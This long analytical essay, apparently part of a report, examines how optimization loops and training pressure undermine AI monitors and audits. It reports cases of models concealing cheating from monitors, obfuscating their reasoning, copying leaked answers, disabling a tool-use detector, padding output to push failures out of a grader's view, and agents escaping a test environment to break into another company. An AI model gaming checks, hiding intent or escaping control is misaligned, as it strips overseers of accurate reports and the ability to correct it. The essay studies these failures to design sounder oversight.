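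A longer search makes this more likely. If one draft in 100 does harm that the monitor rarely notices, the chance of including at least one such draft is 3% in a batch of three, 21% in a batch of 24, and over 99% in a batch of 500. Slingshot AI tried only a few reviewed drafts in each round, which put much less pressure on its safety tests than an unattended loop would.

Training a model can weaken oversight further, because it shifts the model's behavior toward whatever earns more reward instead of relying on chance to produce a high-scoring draft. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes agents that gain reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still increase the agent's total reward after penalties, more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor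 and therefore less safe.

Hochberg works out when a penalty has this effect. In the model, an agent earns a reward of 1 if it appears to complete a task. Cheating costs the agent k, and concealing the cheating costs a further c. The monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability, d_K. If the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, the average payoffs are:

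- open cheating: 1 − d_O − k
- concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k

Concealed cheating therefore leaves the agent better off than open cheating whenever d_O − d_K is greater than c. If honest work cannot complete a task, the agent gains nothing by giving up, so it will keep cheating unless d_K is greater than 1 − c − k.

The insurer's two drafts had detection rates of 0.8 and 0.2. If k and c are both 0.05, open cheating yields 0.15 and concealed cheating yields 0.70. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating to remove the gain. A fine on top of the lost reward could also work, but if the monitor wrongly flags 3% of honest work, the fine would have to be more than four times the reward. The developer could not calculate the fine from the monitor's flags, because the amount depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

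Penalties work better on tasks that the agent is confident it can solve. On those tasks, honest work earns more reward than concealed cheating, and in the theoretical model the penalty restores honest work. Hochberg also reanalyzed 266 published training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, an earlier study that trained coding models under penalties from a deception detector. Programs that passed a test the coding model could see but failed hidden tests were a sign of cheating. Without a penalty, 21 of 29 runs had a gap of more than 30 percentage points between the two pass rates. At the highest penalty, only 13 of 90 did. Penalizing what a detector finds can apparently reduce cheating as well as hide it. However, low detector scores were still poor evidence that a particular model was sound. Of the 67 runs that scored low on two versions of the detector, 33 had gaps of more than 10 points.

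### Penalties that reach a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitoring this text can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Korbak, Balesni and colleagues call this monitoring a "fragile opportunity" in the subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), partly because training pressure could undermine it.

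Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated the effect in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalized a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. As Hochberg recounts, the penalty made the model more capable early in training. With longer training, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning stopped revealing the intent. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to avoid strong pressure on the reasoning and accept some loss of performance, which they called a "monitorability tax".

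Google published similar evidence when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty likely caused the drop in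 mentions.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, and the number it did mention fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who judged the run by the words in the model's reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

A small amount of such pressure may do little damage. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear loss of monitorability in several models whose reasoning the company had graded by mistake during training. OpenAI would still expect a loss under enough pressure, and still aims not to grade reasoning. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had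 about deploying the models.

### Measuring with a monitor and training against it

All of these cases depend on how the developer uses a monitor's flags. If the developer uses the monitor only to measure, each flag goes to a person or a log without affecting which behavior the training reinforces or which version reaches customers. If the developer uses it as a training signal, each flag lowers a reward or eliminates a draft. The optimizer then searches for ways to get fewer flags, which it can do either by reducing harm or by shifting to harm that the monitor misses. An insurer that adds its monitor's flags to the optimizer's score should expect the number of flags to become a less informative measure of harm.

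Choosing between finished versions also counts as a training signal, even if nobody retrains a model. If nine versions fail a release test and the team releases the tenth because it passes, the team has selected that version for passing the test.

OpenAI applies the distinction in its own training. Hochberg reports that when the company's misalignment monitors flag a sample, the sample keeps its reward and stays in the training data, because OpenAI fears that penalizing it would train the model to hide misbehavior. The drawback is that the model may keep earning rewards for misbehavior the company has already found. Hochberg would rather fix the task or test that rewarded cheating, so that cheating earns nothing even when nobody detects it. But developers can only fix the flaws they know about, so this too could favor the cheating that monitors miss.

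Hochberg also proposes a test for concealment, which requires a second monitor that the developer does not use for training or for choosing what to release. In an illustrative run of the model, the first monitor's flags fell about tenfold after the developer introduced a penalty. The independent monitor's flags settled at six times the first monitor's reduced level, because much of the cheating had continued in a form that the first monitor seldom caught. If the cheating had stopped, both monitors would have flagged almost none. The insurer's monthly random sample would also test for concealment, since staff can notice a discouraging reply that the monitor passes. Agreement between two monitors is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the same behavior may escape both.

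*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That decline would be most convincing if it also appeared in tests that the developers did not use to train or choose the models.

Keeping the monitor out of training does not always keep it effective, as Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained three models, without a monitor, on tasks whose rewards contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The models exploited the faulty reward in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for control models trained on a correct reward. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the exploits, because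 the models mostly reasoned about the instructions and then did what the reward favored. A model could write at length about staying within the word limit and then produce an answer three times as long.

Yan and Hewitt had another language model infer what the reward really favored, then added that description to the training prompts. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, as the models began to mention the real reward. For the insurer, a badly chosen score can make its assistant harder to monitor even if the optimizer never receives a flag. If the company fine-tunes the assistant to avoid phone calls while the prompt says to help customers file claims, the assistant's reasoning may still be about helping them file claims.

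These effects can occur even when a model doesn't set out to please its grader. The evidence on whether training produces models that do is mixed. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on a method for detecting models that have come to favor whatever produces their reward over doing the task. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find it.

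### Money, time and coverage

Even a monitor with a sound threshold and no role in training can fail if reviews don't keep pace with traffic. Suppose the insurer's cheaper assistant attracts more users and monthly traffic doubles to 200,000 conversations, of which 2,000 are harmful. Under the strict setting, the monitor now flags 7,540 conversations, but the budget still pays for only 3,770 reviews. Staff read half of the flagged conversations and confirm 800 incidents, the same number as before, so the monthly report looks stable. But the share of harmful conversations they catch has fallen from 80% to 40%. To keep up with growth, the insurer would have to fund reviews in proportion to traffic instead of as a fixed sum.

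Time limits can have a similar effect. To speed up replies, an optimizer might let through any reply that the monitor hasn't finished checking after two seconds. Long, complicated conversations take the longest to check and are also more likely to go wrong. If 10% of conversations run over the limit, and these include 30% of the harmful ones, the monitor catches 560 harmful conversations instead of 800.

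In July 2026, OpenAI had a serious failure of monitoring coverage while testing how well several of its models could hack. As Hochberg describes, the company had switched off the classifiers that usually block hacking to see the models' full capabilities. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI realized that the intruders were its own agents only after Hugging Face announced the attack. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but it was not running at the time. OpenAI was judging its own monitor, but the claim is plausible because the agents had openly discussed in their reasoning how to tamper with the record.

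Competition makes it harder for developers to devote enough resources to checking. Davies and Bearman observe that most leading developers seem to consider it important to be able to monitor a model's reasoning, but each may hesitate to devote resources to this without some assurance that its rivals will too. They recommend that developers publish comparable figures, partly to provide that assurance. OpenAI disclosed that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and released the model despite considerable criticism. Davies and Bearman infer that reputational pressure may not be enough.

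## What has happened when optimization loops graded their own work?

The insurer is hypothetical, but several developers have published records of real optimization loops whose scores went wrong. The most detailed comes from Wahi, who spent months running loops that rewrote prompts to raise their scores from a language-model grader. Nine of the ten test suites dealt with commercial contracts and compliance policies, and in the tenth a model rated the code in 54 software directories. Wahi lists eleven kinds of failure, and four are described in full here because they had quite different causes.

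### Four failures with four causes

In an early prototype, an optimizer rewrote the instructions for a grader that rated code from 1 to 5, trying to bring its ratings closer to those of expert reviewers. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The grader then produced prose without ratings, and the software that read its answers filled in a 3 wherever a rating was missing. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the loop promoted this rewrite, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

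Scoring every program 3 can produce a lower average error than a real grader because 3 is close to the middle of the scale. If experts give three programs 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient grader gives them 4, 4 and 5, the grader is off by 1.33 points on average. A constant 3 is off by only 0.67, even though it gives good and bad programs the same score.

A second failure was copying. Some of the systems had tools for reading files and ran in folders that still held the results of earlier evaluations. They opened those results and repeated the expected answers word for word. On a suite of 47 contract cases, one system got all 47 right this way. When Wahi removed the files and the tools, it got 32 right (68.1%). On five other suites, scores were 100% when the answers were within reach and between 35.3% and 88.9% when they were not.

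In a third case, the optimizer broke no rule. One grader compared the system's explanations with a reference explanation and weighted certain terms heavily. The optimizer's new prompt made the system open every explanation with boilerplate full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects in contracts.

The fourth failure began with a bug in the program that turned human reviewers' comments into labels. The program marked a clause as compliant whenever it did not find a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer had written that the clause was not compliant. The test set therefore listed an agreement as compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. When the system under test correctly pointed out the omission, the grader marked it wrong. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt,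 which improved the score.

Wahi attributes most of the failures to components that held too many powers at once. That fits some of them better than others.

| Failure | What made it possible | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The loop promoted an empty prompt | Missing ratings turned into 3s | Rejecting answers without ratings |
| Systems copied the answers | They could read the answer files | Removing their access to files |
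| Boilerplate raised the score | The grader rewarded particular words | Requiring a gain in accuracy as well |
| The optimizer deleted correct tax rules | A bug reversed a label | Checking labels against reviewers' comments |

A separate auditor would have needed its own evidence to do better, as the clerk at the loading dock has in Clark and Wilson's example. With the same labels, it would also have approved the deletion of the tax rules, and with the same default ratings, it would also have preferred the empty prompt.

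Wahi tried six versions of the code grader, and only the sixth did better than the original, which matched the reference ratings exactly on 25 of the 54 directories. Versions two to five had tighter definitions, caps on the scores of code with known defects, and instructions to verify each step, and they matched on 23 to 25. The sixth left the scoring guide unchanged but made the grader write its reasons before its rating, and it matched on 28. This modest gain is hard to interpret because human experts had rated only 15 of the directories. A model tuned to imitate them had supplied the other 39 ratings, so the comparison mostly measured how well one model agreed with another.

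### How Wahi rebuilt the loop

Wahi calls the redesigned loop PROCTOR. Of its four components, the orchestrator is the only one with tools and the only one that remembers earlier rounds. A round goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator runs the tests and passes the failed cases to the critic.
2. The critic diagnoses what went wrong but may not suggest new wording.
3. The optimizer drafts an edit, which it can neither test nor apply.
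4. The orchestrator puts the edit through four fixed checks. It rejects an edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions, tells the system to read files or run commands, or breaks the format of the prompt or its answers. (The critic can raise the limit on instructions to five when the prompt needs restructuring.)
5. The grader reads the edit and judges whether it is clear, concise, workable and general enough to help with new cases.
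6. The orchestrator applies the edit, runs the tests again, and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

The grader in the fifth step can reject an edit that the fixed checks in the fourth step allow, but it cannot approve one that they reject. Wahi reasons that an optimizer can learn to write edits that a language model will approve, but persuasive wording has no effect on a rule that counts examples.

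A rejected edit goes back to the optimizer, which has up to three attempts and keeps a record of the grader's objections across them. This makes revision quicker, but it also teaches the optimizer what this particular grader will accept. Wahi concedes that a draft which passes on the third attempt may be better or may just be better tailored to the grader.

The extra roles used little computing power. On the largest suite, which had 100 cases, the critic, optimizer and grader together used about 15,000 tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure a model's work. Running the tests used about 45 million. The three roles therefore made up roughly 0.03% of the total, so computing cost is a weak reason for a company to object to separating them.

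PROCTOR also keeps a holdout, a set of test cases that the critic, optimizer and grader never see. The orchestrator chooses it once, before the first edit, and afterwards reads only the overall pass rate. A warning appears if the visible score rises and the holdout score does not. On the largest suite, the visible score rose by 11.1 points and the holdout score by 10.5, and Wahi thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But that holdout had 19 cases, so 10.5 points is two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite can change the result by one case. PROCTOR uses no holdout for suites with fewer than 20 cases, which make up seven of the ten.

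*Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well models improve the software around an agent. It starts the held-out evaluation only after the optimizer's chosen version is frozen, and the optimizer never receives the results. This is stricter than PROCTOR, which reads its holdout score after every round.

### Test cases that no honest system can pass

Wahi discovered the copying through a badly written test. One of the 47 contract cases required the system to report a period in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, so any system that scored 47 out of 47 must have got it elsewhere.

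Wahi now plants such cases and calls them canaries. A perfect score sets off a search for leaked answers before anyone may rely on the result. The insurer could likewise add a past claim to its test file, with a recorded answer that cites clause 94 of a policy that has only 60 clauses. If the assistant ever cites clause 94, it has had access to the answers.

A canary takes almost no effort to write, and it can reveal a leak without anyone having to guess how it happened. But it is a narrow test. It would not have caught the boilerplate explanations, which passed only 80% of the time, or the deleted tax rules. A system that could recognize the canary could also fail it on purpose, though Wahi has not seen this happen. The canary should not count toward the optimizer's score. Otherwise a draft that finds the answer file would score one point higher than the best draft that doesn't, and the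 loop would select for the behavior the canary is meant to detect.

### Thirteen rejections in about fifty iterations

Across about fifty iterations on the ten suites, Wahi counts 13 cases in which the fixed parts of the system rejected or reversed an edit. Six were reversals after the pass rate fell. Of the other seven, three involved edits that told the system to read files or run commands, two involved edits that added too many examples, one involved the empty prompt, and one involved a system that had passed the impossible case.

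The total overstates what the redesign achieved. Wahi counts the empty prompt as one of the failures the gates caught, but elsewhere reports that the gate promoted it and a person found it. The impossible case appears to be the copying incident, which also predates the redesign. The two edits with too many examples came from a clerical error, since the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples per round and the fixed check allowed one.

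Of the remaining nine edits, six had already passed both the fixed checks and the grader, and the worst of them lowered one suite's score from 88.9% to 33.3%. The drop showed up only when the orchestrator reran the tests. But almost any optimization loop discards a change that lowers its score, with or without a separate grader. So the clearest added benefit of the new structure is that it caught three edits that would have sent the system looking through files. Those are worth catching, given what happened when systems could read the answers.

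Wahi did not compare a combined loop with a divided one on the same tasks under equal conditions, and has left the comparison with a control optimizer to a companion paper. Most results come from single runs. All the components belong to one model family, so they may share weaknesses. The roles are also less divided than they look, because the orchestrator still runs the tests, holds the hidden cases, keeps the scorecard and applies the edits. Clark and Wilson's rules would require different parties to perform those duties. Wahi's report is good evidence that optimizers exploit faulty graders, but much weaker evidence that dividing the roles prevents this.

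### When the optimizer can change the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests each new version, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the agent to fix a fault in its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything.

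To detect this, the researchers' software added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version received a score from 0 to 2 on three tasks, with higher scores for fewer imitated calls. After 150 iterations, the best honest version had reached 1.67. Another version had reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It had disabled the detector by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change them.

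The edit would have been easy to miss, because it replaced the markers with tidier records and its code comment described a change of format. The agent need not have intended to deceive anyone, since the loop would have given the edit a perfect score whatever the reason for it.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, and this kind of hacking was more frequent when they did not. But hiding them could not be enough, because the checks relied on a record that the agent's own code produced. The insurer would have the same problem if its optimizer could change what the assistant writes to the log.

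Later evidence suggests this was not an isolated event. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to inspect the published records of five systems that modify their own software or working environment. The model flagged at least one improper change in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations. For the other systems, the figure ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%. Some early changes persisted, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's final best agents still carried an average of 3.5 flagged changes.

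These percentages probably make the problem look more common than it is, because the category includes incomplete records and results attributed to the wrong source as well as inflated scores. The inspecting model also made mistakes: in a test with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the improper ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that false-alarm rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits has a 48% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The finding that flagged changes persist is more useful than the exact rates, because a loop that builds on its highest-scoring version also keeps any improper change that raised the score.

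Locking the scoring files does not guarantee a valid score either. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a loop that restored its evaluator, tasks and tests after every edit. One version still got a perfect safety score that turned out to be an artifact. The optimizer could read the grader's raw error messages, and the loop decided what to accept using the same tasks the optimizer was working on.

A faulty check can do serious damage even when nothing tampers with it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated robot-learning experiment in which one run saved its own program for recognizing success. The program later marked 699 attempts as successful, but 91% of them had failed. That run finished with a 4.6% success rate, while two sibling runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

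### Moving the decision outside the loop

If an optimizer's own score can be misleading, a separate judge could decide which version to accept. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, tried this with an AI agent improving a scientific model of wildfires. The model predicts how much land burns in each region of the world, and an overall score averages its accuracy across regions. A separate program monitored the agent, sent summaries of its results to a second language model acting as a judge, and could make the agent resume work after it had stopped.

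In the clearest run, the agent produced two serious candidates:

| Candidate | Overall score | Change in accuracy for boreal forests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Reject |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accept |

The difference in overall score was well within the noise, but the aggressive version made predictions much worse for northern forests, where fires do occur. An optimizer that kept the highest score would have chosen the aggressive version. The outside judge looked at the regions separately and rejected it.

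The judge ran on the same model as the agent, so a difference in models cannot explain the better decision. Access to the regional results cannot fully explain it either, because the agent's instructions already required regional checks, and an agent working without the outside judge still made results worse in the boreal regions. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the judge's position was the important difference, since it had not produced the candidate and could act after the agent had finished. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on one complete run, and one of their strongest candidates came from a run with no outside judge.

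*EngineTailor* (Qin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter version of the idea to the software that runs AI models. Coding agents propose ways to make this software faster, each working in its own isolated copy. The agents may run the tests themselves, but those results do not count. A process that they cannot edit reruns everything, compares the output with a slow and trusted reference version, and measures the speed of the complete system. In one campaign, the agents completed 23 tasks, and the process accepted three changes.

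The process also checks its own tests by keeping deliberately broken versions of the software and confirming that they fail. To pass, a candidate language model has to choose the same next token as the reference at least 98% of the time. The broken versions agreed with the reference only 12% to 14% of the time on one type of hardware, but 84% to 86% of the time on another. A threshold of 80%, which might seem strict, would have passed the broken versions on the second type.

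Several rejected changes had looked good to the agents that made them. One sped up a single operation by about 50% but slowed the complete system by 56.7 milliseconds. Another was 5.3% faster but failed when the process checked a full sequence of 200 video frames. Conversely, one change that failed a quick local test cut the time per token from 17.96 to 13.61 milliseconds in the complete test.

The insurer could copy the reruns and the broken versions, for instance by checking that its fairness audit fails a prompt written to discourage claims. Copying the reference would be harder, because Qin and colleagues have a slower program that already produces the correct output, and no such program exists for a fair conversation about a flooded kitchen.

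Neither project tested the same loop with and without its outside check while holding everything else fixed. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) came closer. Its agents tried to speed up a program for a simulated processor. The normal setup kept the evaluator out of the agents' reach and recorded every candidate. None of the four reported runs with this protection involved reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the task. When the researchers removed the protection, two of three runs reward-hacked and produced no valid result. The third found a valid solution that took 1,167 processor cycles, close to the best protected run's 1,138.

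This comparison is the most direct evidence available for protecting the evaluator, but it is weak. If the protection made no difference, both hacking runs would still be in the unprotected group about one time in seven. The protected setup also organized the agents' work in other ways, and three of its four runs lacked some other component, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the protection.

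An optimization loop can weaken safeguards even when its scores are accurate. *Masked Erosion* (2026) examined 42 edits that self-improving agents had proposed to their own safety instructions. Seven of the ten edits the loops accepted (70%) relaxed a check, as did 22 of the 32 they rejected (69%), so the loops neither favored nor avoided edits that weakened safeguards. The seven accepted relaxations improved performance on new tasks slightly more than the other accepted edits did, so retesting would not have exposed them. The researchers also applied a second judge to the recorded edits and found that, if it could veto any that weakened a safeguard, it would have blocked all seven and allowed the other three.

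Optimization does not always make cheating more common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports cheating rates for a line of agents that an optimization loop selected by numerical grade. On a type of programming task not used in the selection, the rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% for a later one and 32% for the last. A human-designed agent also cheated at a rate of 39%. The researchers could not tell which rewrites of the agent produced the decline.

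### After one cheat is accepted

Many optimization loops give the optimizer earlier attempts and their scores, so a cheat that passes becomes an example for later attempts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this happens, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents.

The agents solved programming problems from ImpossibleBench, which uses the same principle as Wahi's canaries. One of the visible tests in each problem passes only if the program gives a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. The agents had instructions not to write code for particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had broken the rule against writing code for particular tests.

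Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put them in teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, each labeled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Describing the check also increased cheating among single agents. When told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this.

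Catching a cheat only partly kept later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent could still see the rejected code, and 59 of 172 agents, about a third, cheated too. In another experiment, Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the agent responsible. Copying fell from 96% to 68%.

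Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that an accepted label may work as permission, which would account for the effect of the sentence about the visible tests. The second is that the cheat is a working method, and it stays in the record even after it is rejected. A company that runs an optimizer has to weigh the risk of keeping rejected cheats against the benefit of complete records, which help the optimizer find recurring faults. The insurer's optimizer might learn from a rejected draft why it failed, or it might learn how to cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

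Warnings worked much better before the record labeled the cheat as accepted. When the record carried no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that to 12, and two warnings to 2. But in an experiment where the record had already labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it has passed hidden tests. For the insurer, this favors auditing a new prompt before release rather than waiting to find the fault in next month's sample, by which time the optimizer may have built several more versions on it.

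The effect varied between models and did not always last. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a first cheat would arise on its own in an ordinary deployment.

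## Is a separate auditor independent if it runs on the same model?

The components of Wahi's loop had separate roles but all ran on one family of models, and leading developers now test new models in a similar way. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the development team used early versions of the model to debug its own training and to "diagnose test results and evaluations". The model also measured its own productivity for a researcher who wanted to know how much more work it did per turn. It wrote simple text-matching rules to count users' positive and negative responses, ran them over all the session logs, and reported its conclusions. OpenAI presented this as a sign of the model's usefulness and mentioned no risk to the tests.

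Anthropic made a similar disclosure that month but did name the risk. In the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's test results at release, the company said it had used the model extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure", analyze results and fix problems under time pressure. It warned that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". It did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, because it thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is circular to the extent that that finding came from tests the model had helped to repair.

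A model can also spoil its own tests by mistake. Suppose the insurer's assistant wrongly says that a policy covers slow leaks, and a test case marks that answer as an error. If engineers ask the same model why the test keeps failing, it may misidentify the test's correct answer as the error and change it. Anthropic also warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, which would let a mistake like this through.

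METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's reasons for confidence but does not discuss the debugging. METR agreed that the tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but it was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden such goals. It recommended using several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their judgments, to reduce the risk that the models collude or that a single system misses something important. METR (2026) kept this recommendation when it updated its review.

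Anthropic has since described other ways Claude models help assess Claude models. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, Opus 4.7 summarized several hundred thousand transcripts from the new model's training and rated each summary for worrying behavior. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, read a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, which covers hidden goals, deception and similar problems, and compared it with the company's internal discussions. It judged the draft broadly accurate but noted that no test specifically measured whether Opus 4.8 games its training, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements were desirable. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, again includes a review by Claude.

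The reviewers of Opus 4.8 were sibling models rather than the model under test, and the criticism from Mythos Preview was useful. But when Anthropic did not tell it to avoid earlier reviews, Mythos Preview found its own review of the previous system card and wrote a very similar one.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander give an audit three grades, of which the lowest counts, and these grades can describe how independent a separate auditor is when it runs on the same model. They call the shared components the "substrate", which includes the model and its version, the data that shaped its behavior, its tools, its safety filters and its hosting.

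| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system itself or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The system itself |
| 1 | A second team under the same management | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the same version of the model | The operator or the AI provider |
| 2 | A separate organization that the company pays | At most a cloud provider | A provider that invents records before logging them |
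| 3 | A regulator or other third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No AI model and no source of data | Someone who breaks the secure hardware |

Suppose the insurer's compliance department audits the claims assistant with the same model the assistant runs on, and reads ordinary logs from the AI provider. The department gets 1 for control, 0 for components and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. The assistant would get the same overall grade for auditing itself.

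If a vendor won't disclose which model its auditor uses, Ghanem and Al-Bander allow a grade of at most 1 for components, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". Whatever the grades, they also require a named person to issue the final opinion and sign the report, though an AI system may gather the evidence.

### Tamper-evident and attested records

Clark and Wilson wanted an append-only log, but someone who administers the account that holds the log can often rewrite it. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such changes, though it doesn't prevent them. Software computes a short fingerprint of each record, which changes if anyone alters a single character. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until only one fingerprint, called the root, remains. The insurer could send the root to an outside witness every day. If an engineer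 later deleted a conversation, the remaining records would no longer produce the root that the witness holds.

The auditor can check one entry without the whole log. Each round of pairing halves the number of fingerprints, so 17 fingerprints are enough to confirm that a particular conversation is among the insurer's 100,000.

A witnessed log protects a record only once its fingerprint enters the log, so the insurer or its AI provider could still invent a helpful conversation and log that. Attestation can rule this out. The assistant runs in a protected area of a processor, where the hardware signs a statement of exactly which code and settings are loaded. A signing key tied to that statement then signs each record, so an auditor can confirm that the record came from the approved program. When the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that exposed invented tool calls, attestation would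 have revealed that the code writing the record had changed.

Attestation establishes which code ran, but not whether it behaved well. An authentic record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitors public web addresses and had to exclude 82 of 3,413 because it might have captured only part of their content. In 74 of the 82, the reading had stopped at the same size limit. A signature on such a reading would be valid, but an auditor might mistake part of a page for the whole. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include a description of what it covers and leaves out.

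Anthropic describes a session in which a grading model read the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's transcript and told it to keep working if tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind this message and decided that the grader was wrong. It then stopped using the word "failed" and set out to generate enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the last 400 kilobytes. A grader from another vendor would have read the same misleading text, and so would an auditor with an authentic copy of that text.

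### How much a second opinion is worth

Two checks suffer a common-cause failure when they fail together because of something they share. Suppose the insurer's assistant overlooks an important policy clause in 10% of the conversations where one applies, and a second model that audits its replies would also overlook 10%. If p_A and p_B are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the chance that both miss is

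p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)).

If each model misses the clause 10% of the time, the chance that both miss it is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That chance is 1% if the misses are uncorrelated, 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 10% at a correlation of 1, where the auditor catches none of the other model's misses.

The same reasoning applies to a panel. If every pair of reviewers has correlation ρ, then n reviewers are worth only

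n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied nine language-model judges from seven model families and found that they carried about two independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that this implies a correlation of about 0.44, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) is about 2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.44, or about 2.3. Kohli's judges were scoring generated text, so the figure may not carry over to audits.

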